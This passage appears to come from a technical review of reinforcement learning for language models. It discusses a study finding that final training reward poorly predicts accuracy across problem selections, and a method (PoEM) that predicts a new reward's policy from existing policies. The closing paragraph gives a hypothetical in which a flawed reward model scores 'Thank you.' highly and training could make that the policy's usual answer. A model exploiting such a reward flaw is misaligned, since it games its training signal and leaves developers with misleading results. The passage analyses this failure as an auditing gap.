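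### Training reward and generalization

*CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examined how well the reward curve during training predicts accuracy on new problems. The study used 58 GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-Math models. Every run had a checker as the reward, but the runs differed in which problems the policy trained on. One selection method ranked problems by how strongly they activated 46 attention heads that appeared to matter for reasoning.

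The table shows the results for the seven-billion-parameter model. "Tied groups" are groups in which all 16 traces earned the same reward.

| Training problems | Final training reward | Tied groups | GSM8K | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR, an existing selection | 0.775 | 7% | 85.4% | 21.2% | 15.4% |
| Middle activation | 0.485 | 24% | 83.5% | 20.9% | 17.1% |
| Random selection | 0.470 | 40% | 83.8% | 19.6% | 16.5% |
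| Highest activation | 0.362 | 44% | 84.3% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
| Highest activation, random heads | 0.296 | 33% | 85.7% | 20.5% | 15.8% |
| Lowest activation | 0.265 | 28% | 85.8% | 22.5% | 14.9% |
| Full set | 0.200 | 53% | 83.7% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

The correlation between training reward and accuracy was −0.18 across runs and +0.03 across the seven averages. Chen and colleagues say that the condition with the lowest reward generalized best, but the full set had a lower reward and the worst result on Minerva Math. The accuracy differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. On GSM8K, the standard deviation for the lowest-activation problems was 2.5 points, more than their 2-point lead over random selection.

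The lack of correlation arises because average reward depends on how hard the training problems are. A policy can earn 0.775 on easy problems and 0.265 on hard ones with the same ability. A developer therefore can't use final training rewards to compare runs on different problems, even with a correct reward. A rising checker reward on a fixed set of problems can still be informative.

### Predicting the policy itself

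AUROC and ECE each reduce a reward model to a single number, from which developers have to guess how a policy trained on it would behave. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) try to predict the policy itself. They approximate the policy that a new reward would produce by combining existing policies, all trained from the same starting model but on other rewards.

The idea follows from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β. If π_k is the best policy for reward r_k and π₀ is the starting policy, then

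log(π_k / π₀) = r_k / β + a constant for each problem

If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, the new policy's log ratio is the same weighted sum of the old log ratios, apart from the constant. The method has four steps:

1. Collect several responses to each of a small set of prompts, and score them with the new reward.
2. Subtract each prompt's average from the scores and from the existing policies' log ratios.
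3. Use linear regression to find the weights with which the log ratios best predict the scores.
4. Generate text by adding the weighted log ratios to the starting model's log probabilities at each token, then rescaling.

For example, suppose a token has a probability of 0.2 under the starting model, 0.4 under one existing policy and 0.1 under another, and the policies' weights are 1 and 0.5. The combined value is 0.2 × 2 × √0.5, or about 0.28 before rescaling. Applying the formula to each token only approximates applying it to whole responses, but it makes generation practical.

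Hamidieh and colleagues compared these predictions with policies they trained, mostly from Qwen3-0.6B. In the mathematics experiments, the new reward combined correctness and response length. The predicted policy's accuracy was within 1.3 points of the trained policy's, and its average length was within 15 tokens. The best single existing policy differed from the trained policy by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

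Prediction is harder when the new reward isn't a combination of the old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues identify the cases where it should work with a coverage score, the share of the new reward's variation within each prompt that the log ratios explain on held-out responses. They treated a reward as covered if its score was above 0.3, or above the median in one set of experiments. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the trained policy's gain in reward and was no closer to that policy than the starting model was. Only 3 of the 23 covered predictions failed, compared with 15 of the 27 others. The score works less well across different sets of policies. In one, coverage was near zero, but the predictions still recovered more than half of the gain.

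The method also used policies trained on smaller reward models to predict the result of training on an eight-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. The prediction matched the gain in reward and was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. This could save developers a lot of computation when their reward model is large.

This kind of prediction could also help audit a reasoning reward. A developer could have the predicted policy solve problems with known answers and see whether its accuracy rises with the learned reward. Hamidieh and colleagues haven't tested this use, and they warn that the calibration responses may miss rare failures. The developer would also need suitable existing policies and a fixed reward model, whereas R-AIRL's critic changes throughout training.

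The most serious gap is in predicting responses that no existing policy has learned to favour. Suppose a PRM gives "Thank you." a very high score, but every existing policy writes it exactly as often as the starting model does. The log ratios for that response are all zero, so no choice of weights can increase its predicted probability, except slightly through rescaling. Training on the PRM could still make it the policy's usual answer.
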